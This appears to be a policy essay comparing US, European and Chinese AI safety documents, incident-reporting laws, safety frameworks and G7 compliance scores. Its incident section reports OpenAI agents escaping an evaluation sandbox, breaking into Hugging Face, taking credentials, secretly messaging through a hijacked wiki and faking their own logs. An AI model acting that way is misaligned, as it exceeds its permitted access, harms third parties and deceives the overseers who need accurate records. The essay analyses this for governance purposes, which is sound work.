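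One check would be to run the same analysis on documents from a single jurisdiction, such as NIST's risk framework and the AI Action Plan, or China's safety framework and its generative AI standard. If one government's documents differed from each other as much as documents from different governments do, the three "logics" would be features of texts rather than countries. Guo and Zhang's figures are some evidence of this for Europe. "Systemic risk" occurs 132 times and has as many links as "security", although it belongs to the part of the AI Act that does not treat AI as a certified product.

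Governments may also be able to cooperate without agreeing on what AI safety is meant to protect. American, European and Asian institutes have agreed on good practices for testing models while their governments regulate them quite differently. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War to prevent unintended nuclear detonations, as *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes, and neither had to accept the other's idea of security.

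### Lists of risks

Other researchers have listed the dangers that each government names rather than counting words. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* is a useful baseline because it came out before most of the recent changes in policy. It covers eight government documents (two from the EU, Biden's executive order and five Chinese regulations) and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The researchers went through every line by hand rather than using language models, which can invent content. They found 314 distinct risks and grouped them into 45 categories, then 16 broader ones, then four.

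European and Chinese documents each covered 23 of the 45 categories. For the American order the paper gives both 16 and 20. It also puts the number of categories common to all three at seven but names ten:

- automated decision-making
- unsafe operation of autonomous systems
- advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine and law
- unfair market practices
- misrepresentation
- violations of specific rights
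- privacy violations
- use of sensitive data
- discrimination
- other unlawful or criminal activities

Most of these are ordinary consumer and civil rights problems. Help with biological weapons is not among them, and the only item close to loss of control is the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. In 2024, then, these regulations overlapped mostly on risks other than the frontier risks discussed at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Some risks were covered by only one government, such as harm to workers in the American order and disruption of the social order in Chinese rules.

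Broad categories make agreement easier to find. Nearly any law will match another under "other unlawful or criminal activities". The researchers warn that policies may agree on a general heading without agreeing on the specific risks under it. Harassment, one of the 45 categories, contains 11 specific risks such as bullying, threats and publishing private information, and no company's policy named more than six of them. But the researchers also found considerable overlap among governments at the most detailed level. All three mention biased algorithms, mistakes and the absence of human oversight in automated decisions.

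A count of categories also doesn't measure legal force. The EU's 23 categories include some that appear only in recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of a European law. The AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only seven categories.

### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues asked whether China and the United States understand a risk in the same way, as well as whether it appears in their documents. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, which they read in the original languages. Sixteen of the documents come from companies. The team extracted 430 passages, sorted them by topic and graded the overlap on each topic. "Strong" means that most or all of the material agrees, "moderate" means that there is some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" means that the differences prevail.

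| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; models that nobody can interpret or explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

The texts overlapped less on how to govern AI than on its risks. Of the twelve approaches in the summary, only two had strong overlap: using AI to improve safety, and bringing companies, scientists and officials together. Five had weak overlap, including risk assessments and liability.

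These grades conflict with both of the other studies. Guo and Zhang present reliability as part of what makes the American idea of safety distinctive, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that NIST and China's industry ministry describe it in similar terms, and that a Chinese standard requires tests for it. Privacy is a shared risk in AIR 2024 but the weakest overlap here. This second conflict is easy to explain, because a document that forbids companies to misuse personal data and one that mainly promotes technical methods of protecting it both mention privacy, even though the governments' concerns are less alike.

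The overlap on dangerous capabilities, graded "moderate" overall, varied by topic. It was fairly strong for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the two countries approached the danger differently. Biden's order focused on how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already do with the internet. The Chinese think tank CAICT tested models for answers about hazardous chemicals under "content security", a category that also included gambling and pornography. Concern about models that copy themselves or evade oversight was much more widespread in the United States than in China, and Chinese documents contained little about AI's power to persuade people.

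*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports a related gap among companies. American laboratories defined dangerous capabilities and tested for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically.

Siddiqui and colleagues were looking for topics that the two governments could usefully discuss, and they cover only the areas of strong and moderate overlap in detail. Two of them graded each topic independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not calculate how often coders agreed. The American side depends heavily on Biden's order, which features in most of the comparisons. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages.

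An earlier study shows how the choice of material can decide the result. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by experts and officials. They found people in both countries who worried about an intelligence explosion or about AI escaping human control. But they searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they say they did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. Their collection therefore shows that such worries exist in both countries, but it cannot show how common they are.

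### Four risks that "nobody disputes"

The boldest claim of agreement dates from July 2026, when the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, launched a report in Geneva. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), a notice from one of the hosts, it finds that countries as different as the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa are adopting complementary approaches to extreme risks. It names four:

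- cyberattacks, including interference with systems that control nuclear weapons
- help with biological and chemical weapons
- large-scale manipulation of what people believe
- irreversible loss of human control over AI systems

Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) proposes a global compact limited to such dangers. Countries could keep their own laws but would share definitions, minimum safeguards and ways of reporting incidents. The think tank also argues that countries without leading AI companies have more power than they realize, because they can refuse to import or buy systems that fail their safety requirements.

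The evidence for agreement is much looser than in the academic studies. *The Essential Convergence* (2026), an event page from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), says the report draws on expert consultations in several regions. The report's table of contents has no chapter on method. A popular summary, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), says "nobody disputes" the four risks. Its evidence includes laws in Brazil and South Korea, a draft bill in the US Congress, a voluntary American scheme, an Emirati company's safety framework and a television interview with the US Treasury secretary. These show that people in many countries are discussing the same dangers, but the company's framework does not commit its government, and the draft bill is not yet binding.

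The four risks are also not equally recognized. Weapons and cyberattacks appear in American, European and Chinese texts, though not always in the same ones. Loss of control does too, but the American government's instructions to its testing center omit it. Manipulation is the least recognized. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess it, but neither Biden's list of severe dangers nor California's definition of catastrophic risk includes it. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese documents from 2024 gave it little recognition as a dangerous capability, although Chinese regulators have long worried about algorithms that can mobilize public opinion. Those regulators may see manipulation as a threat to the government, while European regulators may see it as a threat to elections.

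Agreement is harder on numerical thresholds. Sundeep Waslekar, the think tank's president, suggested at the launch that countries could agree to set the threshold for high-risk models at 10^26 to 10^27 operations of training computation, according to ICT4Peace. The EU already presumes systemic risk at 10^25, so a European regulator would have to accept a threshold at least ten times as high or persuade the others to lower theirs.

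It is still fair to make the narrower claim that many governments now recognize three of the four risks. The Paris Call of November 2026 named these three, leaving out manipulation, and China's newest safety framework covers the same three. But listing these risks doesn't show whether governments rank them above unemployment, crime or political unrest.

### Can language models do the comparison?

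Coding documents by hand is slow, and governments produce new ones every month, so staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute tested whether language models could do part of the work. Their paper, *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), compares each of nine documents with the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute. The nine include Biden's order, Trump's AI Action Plan, a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and South Korea's AI law.

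ChatGPT-5.2 first extracted the activities described in each document and assigned them to 15 categories, such as testing, data quality and international cooperation. Five other models then compared each pair of documents, category by category, and gave a score from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). All five received the same extracts and instructions, in Japanese.

The models' scores still varied considerably from model to model, especially on ways of marking AI-generated content, so Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models instead of relying on one. Three human experts also scored two of the pairs, and the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average.

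An error of that size is larger than the differences such a study needs to detect. The experts' scores average 1.84 when they compare the British agenda with Biden's order, and 2.56 when they compare it with Trump's plan. These averages differ by only about 0.7 points, so a model that is off by one or two points could easily reverse their order.

The experts found the British agenda closer to Trump's plan than to Biden's order, both overall and on testing, where the median score was 4 for the plan and 3 for the order. A search for the word "safety" would miss this similarity, because Biden's order had "safe" in its title and Trump's plan rarely uses "safety". By then the British institute had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own name, which may help to explain the match.

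This evidence is weak. The experts worked from extracts that ChatGPT had prepared, so anything it overlooked was missing from their comparison. Semitsu and colleagues describe agreement among the three experts as high, but their scores for the British agenda and Trump's plan differed noticeably in several categories. For security throughout a system's life, they gave scores of 0, 2 and 3. The collection includes neither a Chinese document nor the EU's AI Act, so it cannot settle the disagreement between the other studies.

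The difficulty extends beyond Japanese prompts and these five models. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that policymakers already use commercial language models to score AI bills, even though the scores vary with the prompt and model, and the values behind them are rarely visible. For now, automated comparison is better suited to finding passages for a person to read than to measuring how closely two governments agree.

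### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each method counts as a similarity.

| Method | Two governments are alike if | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting neighboring words (Guo and Zhang) | They surround "safety" with the same terms | Dangers that a document mentions only once, or under another name |
| Listing risks (AIR 2024) | Both name the risk somewhere | How much weight each gives it |
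| Grading passages (Siddiqui and colleagues) | Their passages on a topic express a similar understanding | Topics on which one side is silent |
| Consulting experts (Strategic Foresight Group) | Laws, drafts or company policies raise the same concern | Whether the government has adopted the concern |

Two careful researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the same Chinese standard, depending on whether they list risks or count words. The standard, which the committee TC260 published in February 2024, sets requirements for generative AI and deals mainly with unacceptable content. Wasil and Durgin quote one sentence from it, an instruction to companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. A researcher who lists risks would record that China recognizes loss of control, just as Biden's order did. One who counts words would find the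 standard very different from Biden's order, because so much more of its text is about content.

Listing the risks a document mentions and counting its words can both describe it accurately but give different results, because a document may mention a risk in one sentence and be mostly about something else. Lists of risks tend to show agreement, since a long official document mentions almost every risk at least once, and the longer the documents become, the more they will appear to agree. Word counts tend to exaggerate differences because they pick up legal formulas, drafting habits and differences between languages along with real disagreements about danger.

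The researchers' aims also favoured different findings. Siddiqui and colleagues wanted subjects for dialogue and the Strategic Foresight Group wanted a compact, so both had reason to look for common ground, while Guo and Zhang set out to explain why cooperation fails. These aims do not make the findings wrong, but nobody has yet coded one set of documents from all three powers with both methods and published every passage.

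The line-by-line studies are better evidence of whether governments name the same dangers, because readers can check the passages and a single sentence mentioning "robustness" cannot change the result. They support the moderate conclusion that governments agree considerably on which risks they name, less on how they understand those risks, and less still on how they propose to deal with them.

That conclusion is based on documents from 2024, and coding newer ones would probably change several of the grades. China's safety frameworks have since described models that deceive their testers and resist shutdown, which should increase the overlap on dangerous capabilities. The United States has revoked Biden's order, which provided much of the American material for the comparison on bias, so the two countries may now have less in common on that subject than when Siddiqui and colleagues compared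 them.

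## Do the same words create the same duties?

Governments agree more about the dangers of AI than about what anyone must do about them. The term "incident" is a good way to measure that difference because nearly every set of AI rules now uses it. The rules are also easy to compare, since each must specify what counts as an incident, who reports it, to whom, how quickly, and what penalty a company faces for not reporting it.

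An incident in July 2026 tested several of these rules. During an internal evaluation of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. They took login credentials and some private data. Nobody was injured, and nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company.

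### Europe: does a test count?

The AI Act contains two duties to report a "serious incident", as draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) points out. The provider of a high-risk system, such as diagnostic software, must report to national authorities within 15 days, or within two days in some urgent cases, according to the law firm Freshfields. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report to the European AI Office "without undue delay". Only this second duty could cover the Hugging Face case.

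The break-in may not have been serious enough to meet the Act's definition, which covers harms such as a death or serious damage to property. A stolen password is not by itself one of those harms. The Code of Practice is more helpful because it sets deadlines by type of incident, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI has signed the Code, and the break-in fits the five-day category fairly well.

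It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that nobody outside the company can use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible for the incident. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, concludes that the case probably falls outside the reporting duty. The duty applies to providers of models already on the market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. A legal commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) ("When 'Unreleased AI Models' Enter the Law's Field of View"), finds the same gap in the Act's definitions of "model", "provider" and "placing on the market".

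Other lawyers disagree. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider this incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act.

Two facts support their side. First, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already offered to selected partners in June, also took part, repeating one of the attacks and copying private test data into a public dataset. It is unclear, though, whether that preview put Sol on the European market. Second, the Act's preamble exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model only if, among other conditions, that use does not affect people's rights. A company can less easily claim this once its model has taken someone else's private data. Neither point is conclusive, and no court has ruled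 on the question.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, so the dispute made little practical difference this time, but it may matter more for less famous incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a formal report about a dormant website that OpenAI's agents had taken over to exchange messages. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the company filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", and that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report.

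The exemption for testing is odd because developers usually run their most dangerous tests before release, with safeguards turned down. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as certified ones.

### California and New York: does it take an injury?

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that New York and Illinois define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

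- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

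The first three require actual harm of a kind that did not occur at Hugging Face. Only the fourth could apply, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the case meets all its conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or simply used every available means to finish the task. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so the exception for tests arguably doesn't apply. Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with limited losses falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

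State officials reached the same conclusion. On August 10 a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. On August 26 outside investigators published findings that included evidence that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue than it was in July. The risk condition is still an obstacle, because SB 53 counts a model's unsupervised cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk only if they could reach its threshold for casualties or damage.

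KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That description seems too broad. The exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deceptive behavior, so a model that unexpectedly deceives its developer during a test of something else could still trigger a report.

The Office of Emergency Services defends the high threshold by saying the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But reporting more incidents would add little burden, since, as Arnold and Llerena point out, the law asks for little more than a date and a brief summary. They also object that a company must work out whether a model was deceptive, and what that implies about the risk of catastrophe, before it has to report anything, although reports are meant to help answer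 such questions. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect next year, would probably not cover a similar break-in either, because its shorter deadline applies only to events that meet the definition.

### China and the federal government

The Chinese committee TC260 issued guidelines in September 2025 on emergencies in generative AI services. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines cover three types of incident: harmful or illegal content, data security failures such as leaks, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. Loss of control is not among them. The guidelines grade severity on four levels and call on companies to notify regulators of significant incidents. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is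 an example of the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of the second-highest.

The guidelines are not binding, but China's general cybersecurity rules are. Since November 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China has required most network operators to report sufficiently serious incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into a Chinese company, the victim might have to report within hours. The developer might too, if the agents had also damaged the developer's own network, as OpenAI's agents did. But both would be reporting a breached network, so the regulator might not learn much about why the model disobeyed, even if both reports were complete.

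China's AI rules also share a gap with Europe's. They focus on companies that offer services to the public, and they exempt scientific research, so a model that is still being tested internally may fall outside them.

US federal policy contains no comparable duty to report AI incidents. President Trump's June order on cybersecurity is voluntary for developers, and the industry accord came only in September. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. A person who did what the agents did would probably have committed a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that law does not require developers to report intrusions by their models.

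The case is easiest to classify as an AI incident where that classification has no legal consequences. The OECD's incident monitor lists it as one in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), but software generated the classification, and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

### One break-in under seven sets of rules

| Rules | In force in July 2026? | Does the case count? | Who reports to whom? | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
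|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, but no fines until August 2 | Disputed | Provider to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | Probably, if the Act applies | Signatory to the AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No, according to state officials; lawyers are less certain | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
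| New York RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | Uncertain, same definition as California | Developer to state authorities | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| TC260 guidelines | Published, not binding | Perhaps as a cyberattack, not as loss of control | Service provider to regulators | None that binds | None |
| Chinese cybersecurity rules | Yes, for networks in China | Not this case; a similar one in China might | Network operator to the authorities | 1 to 4 hours | Under general cybersecurity law |
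| US federal AI policy | No such duty | No | Nobody | None | None |

The deadlines are less precise than they look because they depend on when a company "discovers" an incident. OpenAI received a security alert on July 19, linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on July 20 and announced the incident publicly on July 21. Counting from July 20, a report would have been due on July 23 under New York's rule, July 25 under the European Code and August 4 under California's rule. The announcement came before all three. But one of OpenAI's teams had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. If that counts as the discovery, even California's deadline would have passed by the middle of June, weeks before the attack.

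The penalties differ more than the deadlines do. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. However, the EU's AI Office had no power to demand information or impose fines until August 2, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

A required report may also be kept secret. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, so a company can comply fully without the public learning of the incident. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows Europe to share confidential information with other countries if they first make an agreement to protect it.

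### Safety frameworks and tests before release

The rules on developers' safety frameworks are more alike than the incident rules. Rules on testing before release are not.

| Jurisdiction | Safety framework | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Signatories of the Code write one and give it to the AI Office | The Act requires model evaluation; the Code usually adds outside evaluators |
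| California | Large developers must publish one and follow it | No prescribed test, but the framework must explain how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities |
| New York, from 2027 | Nearly the same text as California's | Nearly the same text as California's |
| China | Voluntary | A security assessment for public services able to influence opinion, mainly of content |
| US federal government | No legal duty | Voluntary early access for the government |

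California's law largely requires developers to keep their own safety promises. Fortune (2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI broke its published framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He meant that compliance should be easy, but his description also shows how little the state itself has decided. A developer with strict promises can break the law by doing something that a developer with weaker promises may legally do.

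California adds one duty that applies to unreleased models. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A careful assessment might have warned the state about agents like OpenAI's before July, but the developer decides what it covers.

The word "voluntary" can be misleading when applied to pre-release testing. Huxiu's *GPT-5.6与Mythos5，第一代白宫“许可”的模型* (2026) ("GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5, the First Models 'Licensed' by the White House") argues that the American scheme became, in effect, an approval process within weeks of the June order. OpenAI could at first offer GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had given the government. Anthropic had to halt Mythos 5, and could then supply it only to some network defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department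 used its export powers to restrict foreign nationals' access. If this account is right, American developers faced something close to a license that no AI safety law had created, and they had no published criteria for passing, whereas European providers can read in advance what their regulator expects.

### Are company frameworks becoming the common rule?

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, by James Zhang and colleagues, makes the strongest case for convergence in obligations. They see an "emerging global convergence" around frontier safety policies, their name for these frameworks. Under such a policy, if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must already have certain protections in place. These policies are attractive because people can agree on the commitment without agreeing on whether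 or when a model will reach that capability.

They argue that Europe, California and New York have all built this structure into their rules, and that it also suits China. China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of emergencies into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for warning signs, then respond and rescue people, and finally rebuild. Capability thresholds and planned safeguards would belong to the first phase, and regular tests for dangerous capabilities to the second. Chinese leaders have also asked for such preparations. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

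The first part is well supported. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are statutes, and the voluntary European Code details duties that the AI Act makes binding.

The Chinese part is mostly a proposal. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators make frontier safety policies mandatory, so they plainly don't think China has done so. The documents they describe have very different force:

- Binding: the 2023 measures on generative AI, which require providers of certain public services to register their models and pass a security assessment
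- Official guidance: TC260's safety framework and its emergency guidelines
- Voluntary: a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025, and safety commitments by Chinese companies

The voluntary framework from Shanghai comes closest to Western ones. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. If the Chinese government adopted it as a standard, the argument for convergence would be much stronger.

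Zhang and colleagues also see the numerical pass marks in China's generative AI standard as a precedent, and a sign that regulators are willing to impose standards based on capability. This is less convincing, because a rule that most sampled answers must be acceptable measures how a chatbot behaves, mainly on forbidden content, while a capability threshold concerns what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it. The standard does show that Chinese regulators can write precise tests and make companies take them, which California has not tried to do.

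Even frameworks with legal force do not all give the same protection. In both Europe and California, the developer chooses the thresholds and can change its mind. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 and dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. In California, a company's duty to follow its framework does not cover commitments it has removed. In Europe, however, the AI Office can question whether the remaining safeguards are enough.

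### Could one document satisfy everyone?

A large developer could probably write one safety framework for the EU, California and New York. It would base the framework on the European Code, whose terms are the most extensive and include an assessment of large-scale manipulation, and add whatever the state laws require, such as an account of how the company handles risks from internal use. Because California requires publication, the company would need a public version without trade secrets and a fuller version for the AI Office.

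A shared incident report is also possible, at least in content. A report that satisfied Europe would probably contain everything California wants, but one written for California would probably not contain everything Europe wants. A Commission spokesperson told Reuters that European reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. Companies would have to send the first version by the shortest deadline. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's template states that a report is no admission of wrongdoing.

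Neither document would be enough to put a model on the Chinese market, because the model would still have to pass China's content test. A wrong answer about Taiwan would count against it there even if the developer had an excellent plan for preventing the model's use in biological weapons. The earlier Huxiu commentary nevertheless advises Chinese developers to adopt controls on unreleased models now, including incident reports, isolated networks and monitoring of a model's reasoning, on the grounds that regulators abroad are likely to demand them.

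Combining the American and European frameworks also has a drawback. A promise that a company makes to satisfy the AI Office becomes a legal duty in California once it appears in the framework the company publishes there. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise keeping the California version as vague as the law permits, even if the company has promised the AI Office the same safeguards in detail.

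## Have governments acted on the safety commitments they share?

Nobody can fine a government for ignoring the Bletchley Declaration, whereas the European Commission can fine a company that breaks the AI Act. The only way to find out whether governments meant what they signed is to look at what they did afterwards, and the evidence on that is limited. Researchers have scored how well governments kept some of their AI promises, but hardly any of those promises concerned safety. The most closely watched case, the agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, dates only from September 2026.

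### Why a signature proves little

China sent a vice minister of science and technology, the former AI researcher Wu Zhaohui, to Bletchley in November 2023 and signed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm. Even Sheehan, who argued in 2024 that China was growing more worried about extreme risks, calls the signature a significant marker but "not definitive evidence" that China's top leaders cared about AI safety. The declaration placed no new requirements on anyone. Chinese officials had also complained repeatedly that other countries might shut China out of international rule-making, and signing kept China involved whether or not its leaders feared the harms the declaration described.

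Other signatories had mixed motives too. For instance, a summit without a declaration would have embarrassed the British government, which was hosting it.

An observer learns little about a government's concerns from a promise that is easy to make. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 governments that truly worry about frontier AI would sign such a text, and so would 80 of every 100 that do not. An observer who starts with even odds should then put the probability of real worry at 95 ÷ (95 + 80), or 54%, after seeing the signature. If 40 of every 100 worried governments but only 4 of every 100 others would fund a testing institute with legal powers, seeing such an institute would raise the probability from 50% to 40 ÷ (40 + 4), or 91%.

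Money, staff, laws and enforcement are better evidence that a government cares about safety, because an indifferent government would rather spend its resources on something else. Restraint is even stronger evidence if the government gives up something valuable, such as an early release or a profitable export. Sheehan suggested watching whether China would write dangerous-capability tests into its regulations or set up an AI safety institute like the British and American ones. He expected the institute's mission, leadership and powers to reveal the government's priorities. China presented its counterpart six months later, but it does no testing of its own, so it is a fairly weak signal by Sheehan's standard.

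The governments that sign joint statements aren't always the ones that take costly action. The United States did not join the Paris Call but pays for tests of unreleased models, while the EU endorsed the Paris statement of 2025 and later postponed most of the duties it had set for high-risk systems.

### How the G7 scores its promises

Since 1996, the G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, has published reports on whether G7 members keep their summit promises. Volunteers choose about 20 commitments from a summit and search public documents and news reports for actions that match them. Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The group converts these scores to 100%, 50% and 0% and averages them.

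In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) reports that G7 members' compliance with their AI commitments has averaged 92% since 2018, compared with 78% for G7 commitments on all subjects. Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group, concludes that what leaders promise at their summits, "their governments then do back home".

His average rests on four of the 57 AI commitments that G7 leaders made from 2018 to 2024.

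| Summit | What members promised | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | To promote retraining for people at risk of being left out of new jobs | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | To keep exploring ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | To aim to rally partners around the G7's open, human-centered approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | To have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% |

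Three of these promises are to share information, rally partners or organize talks. The one that requires programs at home has the lowest score. None is a safety duty, and the average leaves out two promises that come closer. The leaders undertook in 2018 to "foster initiatives that promote safety and transparency", and in 2024 to coordinate their AI institutes more closely. The 2018 promise would be hard to score, because a single research grant might count as fostering an initiative.

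The AI commitment that the G7 Research Group chose from the 2024 summit concerned AI at work (*2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, 2025). The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored two from the 2025 summit, one to keep funding programs that help small companies adopt AI and the other to use AI in energy systems and supply chains. The table compares these scores with each member's average for all 20 commitments and with the averages that the G7 Research Group published for the previous summit.

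| Member | AI for small companies (2025) | AI in energy (2025) | All subjects, 2025 interim | All subjects, 2024 final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 100% | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| European Union | 100% | 100% | 93% | 98% |
| United Kingdom | 100% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| United States | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Germany | 50% | 100% | 65% | 95% |
| Italy | 100% | 100% | 65% | 93% |
| Japan | 50% | 50% | 63% | 90% |
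| France | 50% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Average | 75% | 81% | 75% | 92% |

The last two columns are not directly comparable, because interim scores cover only about six months. The average for 2024 rose from 88% to 92% between the interim and final reports. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (2026) extends the 2025 assessment to June 1, 2026.

The commitment to promote security measures that will withstand quantum computers was the closest to a protective duty among the six digital commitments in the interim report. It had the lowest score, 63%, and only Canada and the United States complied fully. One commitment can't establish a pattern, but this result is a reason not to assume that promises about safety would score as high as those about AI.

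The method has other limits. Arranging a meeting earns as much credit as passing an unpopular law. Governments also get credit for things they would have done anyway, and most were going to help small companies use AI whatever they had agreed in Kananaskis. The scores depend heavily on which commitments are chosen. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 summit, puts the group's average for 22 digital commitments at only 74%, slightly below the G7's overall average.

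The leaders' commitments have also shifted away from risks. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments of 2018 dealt with risks, compared with eight of the 47 in the 2025 statement on AI. Full compliance with the 2025 commitments would therefore mostly show that governments had promoted AI.

China isn't a member of the G7, but it belongs to the G20. The G20 Research Group, a sister group in Toronto, monitors whether G20 members keep their pledges. Its *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) covers a pledge to work together to share AI's benefits and "mitigate risks". The pledge at least mentions risks, though it combines two very different aims.

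### What became of the summit promises

Nobody appears to have assessed the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris promises by a common standard, but we can roughly tally which ones governments have kept from what they have published since.

| Promise | What followed | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: identify shared risks through science | Two editions of the International AI Safety Report | Yes |
| Bletchley: build safety policies in each country, which may differ | Laws in some places, voluntary schemes in others | Too vague to judge |
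| Seoul: make testing methods compatible | A network of institutes, joint tests and an agreed list of good practices | Partly |
| Seoul: work towards proposals for risk thresholds before the next summit | No thresholds in the Paris statement | Not in the statement |
| Paris, 2025: keep addressing risks to information integrity | The statement sets no target | Too vague to judge |

Governments did best at keeping their promises to study and compare. This work is useful, since regulating a danger sensibly requires being able to measure it, but it mainly takes up the time of scientists and officials. Agreeing on thresholds for intolerable risk would have been more demanding, because governments would then have to decide what to do when a company's model reached one. The Paris Call of November 2026 is too recent to judge.

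The Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries, similarly finds that laws, strategies and international commitments are spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement tools needed to protect human rights, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The index focuses on rights, so it doesn't measure whether governments are ready for a model that escapes control.

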